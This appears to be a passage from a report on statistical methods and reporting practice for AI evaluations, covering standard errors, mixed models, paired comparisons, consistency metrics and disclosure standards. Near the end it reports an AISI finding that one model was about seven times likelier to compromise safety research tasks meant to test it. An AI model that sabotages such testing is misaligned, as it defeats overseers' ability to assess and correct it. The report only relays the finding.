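The first section distinguished chance in the choice of questions from chance in the model's responses. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) builds on this distinction to define two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. The estimated score is often the same for both, but the standard errors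 can be very different.

The calculation needs two variances. $W$ is the variance within questions, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. $B$ is the variance between questions, which comes from some being harder than others. With $n$ questions and $K$ trials of each,

$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nK}} \qquad\qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}$$

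For the first model in the table above, only the scores on the 40 undecided questions vary from trial to trial. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the average variance over all 200 questions is $W = 40 \times 0.25 / 200 = 0.05$. The total variance of a single response is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so $B = 0.24 - 0.05 = 0.19$.

| Trials per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
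|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.1 points |

Five trials reduce the first error by more than half but hardly change the second, because asking the same questions again doesn't show how the model would do on others. The evaluator could also reduce the second error to 3.2 points by adding 40 new questions and asking all 240 once, which takes 240 responses instead of 1,000.

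A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 responses as 1,000 independent questions. The basic formula then gives an error of about 1.5 points, which is twice the correct value for benchmark accuracy and half the correct value for generalized accuracy.

Most readers of a score want to know the model's generalized accuracy. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, says that we "almost never care about those particular items". The furniture shop needs generalized accuracy because its customers will send new messages. Benchmark accuracy is the right choice when the fixed set itself matters, such as when a contract requires a model to get 60% on a named test or another group is checking whether it has reproduced a result. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example,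 one model may well be better at these 200 questions without any good evidence that it is better at science questions in general.

Extra trials help more when the model often gets the same question right on some trials and wrong on others. Miller (2024) works through a case in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* where success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one trial per question, two trials then reduce the variance of the score by a third, and unlimited trials reduce it by two thirds. In the 200-question example, even unlimited trials would reduce it by only a fifth. A pilot that runs a few dozen questions several times each would give an evaluator a rough idea of which case is closer to theirs.

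Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores steadier. At temperature zero, a model may always answer correctly a question it would have got right 60% of the time, and never answer correctly one it would have got right 40% of the time. Responses to each question stop varying, but scores differ more between questions, and extra trials can't reduce that variation. In Miller's example, the minimum variance triples. If the model can answer without reasoning first, it is better to use the probability it assigns to the right letter as the score. This removes the randomness in the response without changing the model's behaviour.

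### Generalized linear mixed models

Keller and colleagues also recommend the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method already common in other fields.

1. Treat each trial as the toss of a weighted coin. The chance of success, $p$, depends on the model and the question.
2. Convert each chance into log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A chance of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 2.2 and 10% about −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding effects together can never produce a chance above 100%.
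3. Write the log-odds for model $m$ on question $i$ as a sum, $a_m + b_i$, where $a_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is how easy the question is.
4. Estimate each model's ability separately (a fixed effect), but assume that the easiness of the questions follows a bell curve, and estimate how wide the curve is (a random effect). The combination of fixed and random effects makes the model "mixed".
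5. Have a program find the abilities and the width that best explain the whole grid of results.
6. Average the predicted chance of success over the bell curve to get generalized accuracy. If a model's ability is 1 and the curve has a standard deviation of 2, the model gets a question of average difficulty right 73% of the time, but its accuracy over the whole range of questions is about 65%.

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). The estimated scores were similar to ordinary averages. On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, followed by averaging several trials per question and then the simple formula.

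The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was particularly difficult for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so questions labelled "easy" may not be easy for models. NIST suggests that the mixed model's difficulty estimates can help identify faulty questions.

Separating the variance between questions from the variance across repeated attempts can reveal differences that an average hides. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The table questions varied more in difficulty, but the models answered each one more consistently when asked again. Repeating the run would therefore steady the logic score more than the table score, while adding new questions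 would do more to steady the table score.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes one bell curve for all the questions, which would fit poorly if a benchmark combined school exercises with research problems. It also assumes that the same questions are hard for all models, so it doesn't fit well when a model is strong in chemistry but weak in physics. Analysts can add terms for such patterns, and NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check the assumptions. But if the assumptions are badly wrong, a narrow interval is worse than a wide one, because readers will trust it more. For a small team with one benchmark and one or two models, the formulas in the previous part are probably enough.

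Some researchers already use mixed models on AI results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested the same prompts with and without web search, among other conditions, and added a random effect for each prompt because repeated answers to a prompt aren't independent. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had AI models answer yes/no questions about 200 research papers and added a random effect for each paper.

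### Questions that share a source

If five questions refer to the same passage and the model misunderstands the passage, it may get all five wrong. The group then provides less information than five unrelated questions. When all groups have the same size $m$, the corrected standard error is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = SE \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two questions in the same group. At a correlation of 0 the correction disappears, and at 1 each group counts as a single question. Suppose the 200 science questions came from 40 passages with five questions each and a correlation of 0.5. The standard error would rise from 3.5 to 6.0 points, as if there were only 67 independent questions.

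Groups in real benchmarks often differ in size. Miller gives a more general formula that sums the products of deviations from the mean over every pair of questions within a group. He applied it to results from Anthropic models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (the same mathematics problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |
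| RACE-H (reading passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Correcting for questions that share a passage triples the standard error for DROP, so its 9,622 questions give only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The same correction hardly changes the error for RACE-H, which also groups its questions by passage, so an evaluator has to calculate the effect from the results rather than guess it from the benchmark's design. Even the corrected error is unreliable when there are only a few groups.

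Many published standard errors are probably too small for similar reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true standard errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

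When two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and work with the differences $d_i$:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

Suppose model A gets 120 of the 200 science questions right (60%) and model B gets 134 (67%). Both models get the same 114 questions right, only A gets another 6, only B gets another 20, and neither gets the other 60. An evaluator who treats the two scores as independent combines their standard errors and gets a standard error of 4.8 points for the difference. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −2.4 to 16.4 points, so B might not be better than A.

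The paired calculation uses the difference between the models' scores on each question, which is 0 on the 174 questions where they agree, 1 on 20 questions and −1 on six. The variance of these differences is about 0.125, so the standard error is 2.5 points and the interval now runs from 2.1 to 11.9 points. This is good evidence that B is better on questions like these, and it required no additional data.

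Pairing helps when the models tend to do poorly on the same questions, which Miller expects even of unrelated models. But it requires results for each question, and developers often publish only averages. Miller suggests that reports on several models include the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Power analysis reverses the calculation. The evaluator decides which difference, $\delta$, they would be sorry to miss, and works out how many questions they need to detect it. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

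$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\text{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

The furniture shop planned to license the cheapest model within three points of the best, and to test with 300 messages. If its models disagree about as often as A and B, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,100 messages with one trial each. With 300, the shop could expect to detect only differences of 5.7 points or more. If half the variance of 0.125 comes from chance in the responses, running five trials per message would reduce the requirement to about 650 messages.

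Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the difference is small. If the interval for the best model's lead over the cheapest runs from −2 to 9 points, the lead isn't statistically significant, but it could easily be more than three points. To apply its rule safely, the shop needs an interval that lies entirely below three. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses this approach, with limits set in advance, to show that two versions of a model behave alike.

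Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models takes 969 questions if their success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. He uses 1/9 for the variance of the differences, but the correct value is 1/12, which lowers the number of questions to 727. Both figures assume that the evaluator can read the models' success probabilities directly. If each model instead writes one response per question, the evaluation needs about 3,600 questions. With ten responses per question, it needs about 1,000.

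Extra trials therefore help far more here than they did for the first model's generalized accuracy, partly because pairing removes the variation in difficulty that the two models share, so chance in individual responses accounts for more of the remaining variation. For 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, Miller calculates that collecting ten responses per question instead of one would lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5 (with the slip corrected, from 12.9 to 6.8). Several responses per item may still be too few. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) examined several of the few reference test sets with more than one response per item and found that even these had too few.

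### Comparing many models

With 22 models there are 231 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 12 significant differences by chance. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but it makes real differences hard to detect when there are many pairs.

An evaluator who only wants to compare each model with the current one needs just 21 comparisons, and Dunnett's test is designed for this. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* used it to compare models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and found no evidence that four of them differed from it. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences an evaluator reports, which suits a broad search better than a single important decision. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave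 Unmeasured* applied it to the main tests and labelled the others exploratory. *evalci* (2026) describes a free library that handles multiple tests, paired results and clustered results.

If a developer reports two near-copies of a coding test, a ranking that weights all benchmarks equally counts coding twice. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) reduces the weight of benchmarks with similar descriptions. When exact copies of some benchmarks were added to a collection, models moved by an average of 0.63 places under this method and 1.95 under equal weighting. However, the method was no better than equal weighting at predicting results on held-out benchmarks.

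All these calculations account only for the random variation that the evaluator includes in them. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* quotes a warning from Practice 3.1 of the draft that an analysis may not account for the prompt format or the conditions of the task.

### The Princeton reliability metrics

In that comment, the Princeton researchers ask evaluators to analyse variation between runs for its own sake. They want Practice 3.1 to recommend reporting how results vary on each task, the worst outcomes, and the severity of failures. Their evidence comes from the tests mentioned earlier, which covered 14 models in more than 500 runs and used twelve metrics in four groups.

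| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome when repeated; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change, and when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration (stated confidence matches the success rate); discrimination (confidence is higher for successes than for failures); Brier score, which combines the two |
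| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rules; severity of the violations that occur |

To measure outcome consistency, they run each task several times, take its success rate $\hat{p}_t$ and average over all $T$ tasks:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl[\,1 - 4\,\hat{p}_t\,(1-\hat{p}_t)\,\bigr]$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds exactly half the time contributes 0. An agent that fails every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the metric is useful only when reported alongside accuracy. It also overstates consistency when there are few trials. With the study's five runs, an agent that succeeded or failed at random with equal probability would average 0.2 rather than 0.

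*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the comment. The published version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency. Overall reliability, an average of the first three groups, still improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench, the customer service test, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants that involve browsing and handling files.

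The details are more useful than the overall score. Recent models were much better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Most handled tool failures well but remained sensitive to rewording, so "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" might lead to different results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the error the furniture shop fears.

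The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is harder to assess. Two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum for most models, so the overall score had less room to rise than accuracy. For τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues sensibly used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors, but a success rate of 60% on 26 independent tasks has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, so small improvements would be hard to detect. They also used a single scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give different results.

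### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its benchmark has 136 families of prompts, each with an original and three variants that change names, layouts or details. The researchers ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models and had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the answers.

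The main score is the chance that a model gets all four prompts right four times each, or 16 successes in a row. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged only 86% on this stricter score, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The strict score fell less than it would have if the errors had been random, because the models' errors were concentrated on certain prompts. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each of 16 attempts would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time, and the models did much better than that. Kelly and colleagues estimate that, averaged over the models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times.

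For GPT-6.2 Astra, almost none of the shortfall came from variation between runs. Its pass@4 on single prompts was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so its answers to nearly every prompt were always right or always wrong. Its score on families was lower because it reliably failed a few variants even though it could solve others in the same family. A user would still find this inconsistent, but repeating the same prompt wouldn't help.

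Requiring 16 successes also makes rare problems expensive. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of attempts, which reduced its score on families by 4.4 points.

Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in an earlier group had failed it at least once, so the figures don't measure how often models fail on everyday requests. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. The prompts therefore weren't chosen to defeat those 16, but they still come from areas where models are weak.

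There is also no comparable human score, because people answered only the original prompts, once each. They got 90.8% right, less than each of the five best models. Most people would probably make at least one mistake in 16 attempts at counting mugs.

Most models scored 100% on the easier standard of at least one success in a family. The basic formula gives a standard error of zero at 100%, which clearly understates the uncertainty, so Kelly and colleagues used a Wilson interval instead. When all $n$ results are successes, the interval's lower end is $n/(n+3.84)$. That gives 97.3% for 136 families, but only 84% if all twenty conversations in the shop's light test succeed.

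### When to report consistency

A consistency score may add little when choosing between models. On Humanity's First Exam, ranking the 18 models by the strict score gives almost the same order as ranking them by single attempts. Only two neighbouring pairs swap places, and both differences are well within the margin of error. Similarly, in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), only 79% of individual tests gave the same verdict in all three runs, but the models' average scores correlated almost perfectly between runs.

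High accuracy also leaves little room for inconsistency. An agent with an average success rate of 98% must score at least 0.92 on the Princeton outcome consistency metric, while an agent at 60% could score anywhere from 0.04 to 1. The metric is therefore most informative for agents with middling accuracy, which many agents have on difficult tasks.

A consistency score is much more useful for deciding how to deploy a model. Staff can take over the messages that a model gets wrong only if it fails on the same ones each time, as in the earlier example of two equally accurate agents. Predictable errors don't by themselves reduce the shop's expected losses from wrong refunds, which depend on the average error rate and the size of the refunds. Consistency also matters when one failure ruins a longer job. If an agent has an independent 97% chance of getting each of 16 steps right, it will finish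 only about 61% of jobs.

The evaluator should choose k to match the planned use and fix it before seeing results, since the same model can score well at k = 2 and very poorly at k = 50. Reporting the number of successes on each item is safer still, because readers can then calculate the score for any k up to the number of trials.

The main argument against measuring consistency is that repeating messages leaves fewer trials for new ones, which makes the accuracy estimate less precise. Suppose the shop can run 1,500 conversations per model and its messages vary in difficulty like the 200 science questions. Five trials on each of 300 messages would give a standard error of 2.6 points for generalized accuracy. One trial on each of 1,500 messages would give 1.3 points but no information about consistency. The shop could instead run 1,000 messages once and a random 125 of them four more times.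 The standard error would then be about 1.5 points, and the shop would have five trials on enough messages to see whether the model's mistakes repeat.

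## Reporting results and qualifying claims

An interval of 53% to 67% is of little use to readers who don't know which model the evaluator tested, on what questions or with which settings. In the third stage of its draft, NIST therefore asks evaluators to share details and data (practice 3.2) and to make qualified claims that go no further than the evidence (practice 3.3).

The run record already contains most of the details to report. Practice 3.2, as quoted in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Readers can't tell from a score of 60% which questions the model got wrong. If the report also marks each of 200 questions as one or zero, another group can make a paired comparison with its own model or spot a question that every model fails.

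NIST labels releasing transcripts an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to present transcripts as a prerequisite for judging safety, as well as an aid to reproducing results, because final scores can miss rule violations. They had a language model check agents' transcripts against fixed rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and quote the evidence for each violation.

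An evaluator has to know what kind of claim they are making before they can qualify it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework based on the theory of psychological testing, starts by distinguishing claims about a criterion, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, from claims about a construct, such as scientific reasoning. Claims about a construct need more support than the score alone.

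### Rewriting an overstated claim

Suppose the evaluator tuned the setup on other questions, ran Model A once on all 200 science questions and got the familiar 120 right answers. A press release might say "Model A is 60% accurate at scientific reasoning". A qualified version could read:

> The 3 November 2026 release of Model A correctly answered 120 of 200 four-option science questions (60%). The 95% interval for its success rate on similar questions is 53% to 67%. Guessing would score about 25%. The evaluators ran version 1.0.1 of the benchmark once, through the developer's own service, with high reasoning effort, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 8,000 tokens and no tools. All the questions are in English, and experts dispute three of the answers. The evaluators did not check whether the questions were in the model's training data.

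Each phrase rules out a reading that the press release allows.

| Phrase | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| "3 November 2026 release" | The result applies to every model sold under the same name |
| "four-option science questions" | The evaluators measured scientific reasoning in general, or answers written without options to choose from |
| "53% to 67%" | 60% is the model's exact success rate on questions of this kind |
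| "Guessing would score about 25%" | The model knows 60% of the answers (if it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knows about 47%) |
| "version 1.0.1" | Readers can compare the score with one from the older, faulty grader |
| "once" | The model would get the same 120 questions right every time |
| "developer's own service, with high reasoning effort" and the other settings | Another provider or a cheaper setting would do as well |
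| "no tools" | The model would score the same with a calculator or a search engine |
| "All the questions are in English" | The score holds for other languages |
| "experts dispute three of the answers" | The answer key is beyond doubt |
| "did not check" the training data | The score must reflect ability and not memory |

The limitations listed at the end differ a lot in importance. Three disputed answers can change the score by at most 1.5 points, much less than the width of the interval. Contamination could account for a far larger part of the score, and nobody knows how much. A long, unordered list of caveats can hide the most important one, so it helps to say which could overturn the conclusion.

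The Princeton researchers suggest further qualifications for practice 3.3. They don't want evaluators to present a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably, or to assume that a more accurate model is also more reliable. They also want claims to distinguish augmentation, in which a person works alongside the system, from automation, in which it acts alone. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to draft replies for the furniture shop's staff but not to pay refunds by itself.

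Many people will read only the headline, which is too short to list every test condition. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers, because evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. An underwriter may not read as far as the temperature setting. A headline can still say "Model A scored 60% on 200 multiple-choice science questions, give or take 7 points". This is hardly longer than the press release and avoids its worst error, the phrase "scientific reasoning". The settings can follow for readers who need them.

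### What to publish and what to withhold

Canada's contribution to the Network's series of posts, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, covers evaluations of all kinds. ISED is the country's innovation department. It recommends being as open as possible by default and sets a minimum of five disclosures:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it is meant to inform
- the method, including what the evaluators measured and how
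- the model or system and its settings
- limitations and statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

ISED argues that readers need this information to interpret a result, decide whether it applies to their own situation, judge the quality of the evaluation and, where feasible, replicate it. More openness also lets other researchers find flaws. The purpose matters because the same score can mean different things. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time may look safe if each user asks once, but not if an attacker can rephrase the request hundreds of times. The date of a dataset can also matter because some correct answers change over time, as in ISED's example of a question about who is currently Prime Minister of Canada.

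ISED recommends that almost all evaluations report confidence intervals. It calculates that a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, and warns that a second model that answers 87 correctly may not be better, since the intervals overlap. The warning is sensible, but overlap is a poor test when both models answer the same questions, as the earlier paired comparison showed.

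ISED advises withholding three kinds of material from public reports. The first is hazardous content, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons. Evaluators can instead describe how they built and validated the dataset, and perhaps add invented examples. The second is methods for getting around a model's safeguards, since attackers could follow them. ISED also advises against releasing a benchmark in full, because its contents may end up in the training data of later models.

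Evaluators can share details with selected parties that they withhold from the public. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers of the tested system, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. After a cybersecurity test, evaluators could therefore publish how often attacks on the safeguards succeeded, but share the prompts that worked privately with the developer.

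How many test items to hold back is an open question. ISED argues that withholding a few isn't enough, because developers can use the released ones to generate similar training material. Holding back more items can also make contamination easier to detect statistically. Suppose the science benchmark's creators publish 150 questions chosen at random and keep 50 secret, and a later model scores 75% on the public questions and 60% on the secret ones. The gap suggests contamination, but its standard error is about 7.8 points, so chance could just about explain it. With 100 questions in each group, the standard error would be about 6.5 points, and the same gap would be stronger evidence of contamination.

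Private test sets also become less secret with use, because an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service sends the developer every question. ISED considers impartial third parties well suited to keeping private test sets, and NIST's AITE programme is an attempt at this.

### Checking a result when the items are secret

Outsiders can still check a good deal without seeing the questions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, discuss a private test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's report gives the number of questions, 33, but no example, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. Reed and colleagues argue that a single example, with dangerous details removed if necessary, would clear up much of this uncertainty and preserve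 many of the benefits of a private test.

Even on its own, the number of questions helps readers interpret a score. With 33 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so a reader can dismiss a lead of three or four points over an older model. The number of questions also limits which scores are possible. If each answer is marked right or wrong, 20 right answers give 60.6% and 21 give 63.6%, so a score of 62% can't come from a single run. A reader who saw that figure could ask whether the evaluators averaged several runs, gave part marks or left out some questions.

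Outsiders can also ask how well the grader agreed with people, how human experts scored, and whether the model did worse on secret questions than on public ones. Evaluators can report all of this without revealing any test questions.

Without the test items, readers cannot check some things, such as whether the answer key is right or whether an empty response can pass. The audits described earlier found such faults only by examining the tasks themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it in their report. The statement's value depends on what the body did. It would be very useful if it confirmed that two experts had tried every question and agreed with the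 key, but of little use if it confirmed only that the test exists.

Alternatively, someone else can test the model with their own private questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, evaluated two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. The model scored higher than all the human experts on SecureBio's tests of expert knowledge. SecureBio states that OpenAI's filter for biological content was off during the tests. The result is therefore evidence about the model's knowledge, not about what the public could get from the released product.

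### Three reporting formats

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups, in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Five groups cover the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, the model's results and the comparison with people. The sixth covers interpretation, which most other formats leave out. Its criteria include whether the developer said what result would prove its conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. STREAM comes with a three-page template. The checklist assesses only the reporting, so a clear report of a bad test can meet the standard.

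Every Eval Ever, the project in which Batzner and colleagues reran parts of HELM, stores results in a machine-readable format, with one record per run. A simplified record for the science benchmark might contain the following.

| Part of the record | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Type of source | Evaluation run (not copied from a paper or leaderboard) |
| Source | Evaluator's relationship to the developer | Third party |
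| Model | Identifier | Model A, release of 3 November 2026 |
| Model | Platform | The developer's own service |
| Settings | Temperature | 0.7 |
| Settings | Maximum tokens | 8,000 |
| Settings | Reasoning | High |
| Result | Score | 0.60 |
| Result | Standard error | 0.035 |
| Result | Is a lower score better? | No |
| Result | Range | 0 to 1 |
| Individual items | Companion file | 200 lines, each with a prompt, response, correct answer and score |

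A record of results should include even details that seem obvious to people, such as whether a higher or lower score is better, because a program can't guess them. Batzner and colleagues point out that a score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on many programming tests.

The project accepts incomplete records because requiring every field would exclude most existing results. Contributors omit unknown settings instead of filling in defaults. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, and corrections appear separately. The collection therefore includes both conflicting scores for LLaMA 65B, along with the information that explains the difference.

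This record contains nearly all the conditions in the qualified claim, but no argument that the questions measure anything useful. Evaluation Cards, introduced by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, add some of that context. Their software combines Every Eval Ever records with information about the model and a description of the benchmark's goals, scoring and limitations, which another program generates from the benchmark's paper and files. It then shows readers four kinds of information:

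- whether any settings needed to repeat the run are missing
- how complete the benchmark's documentation is
- who reported the score, and which risks the benchmark carries
- whether scores from different setups or organisations disagree

The cards also record exactly where each score comes from. Reuel and colleagues use GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" as an example. The score is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Comparing it with a score on a different part of MATH would mean comparing different tests.

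Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The research view lists missing settings by name. The summary view, meant for regulators and other non-specialists, might show the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The cards include no grades or pass mark. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind both projects, treats an empty field as "a claim not made" and never estimates a missing score.

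| | STREAM | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A dangerous capability test and the conclusions a developer draws from it | One run of a model on a benchmark | All collected results for a model or benchmark, with background |
| Main readers | Outside experts who review safety claims | Researchers who analyse many results | Researchers, and policy staff who need a summary |
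| Who supplies the information | The developer or evaluator writes it | Contributors submit records, often with automatic converters | Software assembles it from existing sources |
| Main gap | Comparing many reports takes a lot of reading | It doesn't explain what a score means for a decision | It can show only what others have published and the software has collected |

For a small evaluator, the formats work best together. The furniture shop could export its settings and scores automatically and write a page about the evaluation's purpose, grader and conclusions. STREAM's questions about weapons don't apply to a refund assistant, but its question about what result would prove the conclusion wrong does. NIST is also preparing templates for public documents about AI more generally, and published a draft in July 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei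 and Dunietz, 2026).

### How complete current reports are

To design the cards, Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. They then applied the cards to 101,843 public results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

One study found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, none of the results included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent. On 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and independent evaluators had reported, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, while the independent evaluators' entries gave an average of 16.6%.

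Batzner and colleagues report a higher figure for temperature, 23%, probably because they averaged over formats. That gives a small, well-documented source as much weight as a huge leaderboard that publishes only scores.

The typical benchmark had three of the 28 documentation fields that Reuel and colleagues looked for, or 10.7%. This figure probably understates how well creators document their benchmarks. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description from the program that reads papers, so the typical benchmark almost certainly lacks one. Its creators may have documented it thoroughly in a paper that the program hasn't processed. Some of the missing settings may also have been published elsewhere, since part of the collection comes from leaderboards that may omit them. A buyer who sees only the leaderboard would still lack those details. The study is therefore better evidence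 of how little information accompanies a published score than of how little evaluators wrote down.

Independent checks of scores are also rare. In the study, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Different organisations had reported on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That threshold ignores chance variation between runs, so not every disagreement means that someone made a mistake, but readers can't tell which ones do without the settings.

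Reed and colleagues compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria. Usually, two of the three researchers judged each test independently, and all three settled disagreements. The companies could comment before publication.

Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria on one test or another, but no report came close to that on any single test. The best single-test results were 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. Each company could therefore improve a lot by copying what its competitors already do. None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

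Leaving out a caveat about a test's format can mislead readers. OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory procedures. In the version with one correct option, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later had both models select all the correct options, a harder task, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. A reader who took the first result as evidence that o3 was no more capable than o1 would therefore have been wrong. OpenAI stated the format in its report but didn't warn that the easier format might hide a difference. It could hardly have compared the two formats, though, because SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

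These three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed. Some other companies had published no report on their main models.

More recent reports have some of the same problems. In 2026, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier reports and with others from OpenAI and Google. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because they depend on Anthropic's internal test software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public service doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credits Anthropic with disclosing more than those companies about contamination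 and about how its models compare with competitors', but notes that Anthropic has stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic placed a finding by the UK's AISI beneath a reassuring headline in the report, without emphasis. AISI found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which means working against attempts to test it. The finding would still be marked as disclosed on a checklist. Practice 3.3 is the better remedy because it requires a qualified claim to include the evidence that weakens it.

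Agents are documented even less thoroughly. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index in which only four agents had their own system card, a technical report from the developer. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, for the same reasons that whole systems are worth testing.

### Objections to full disclosure

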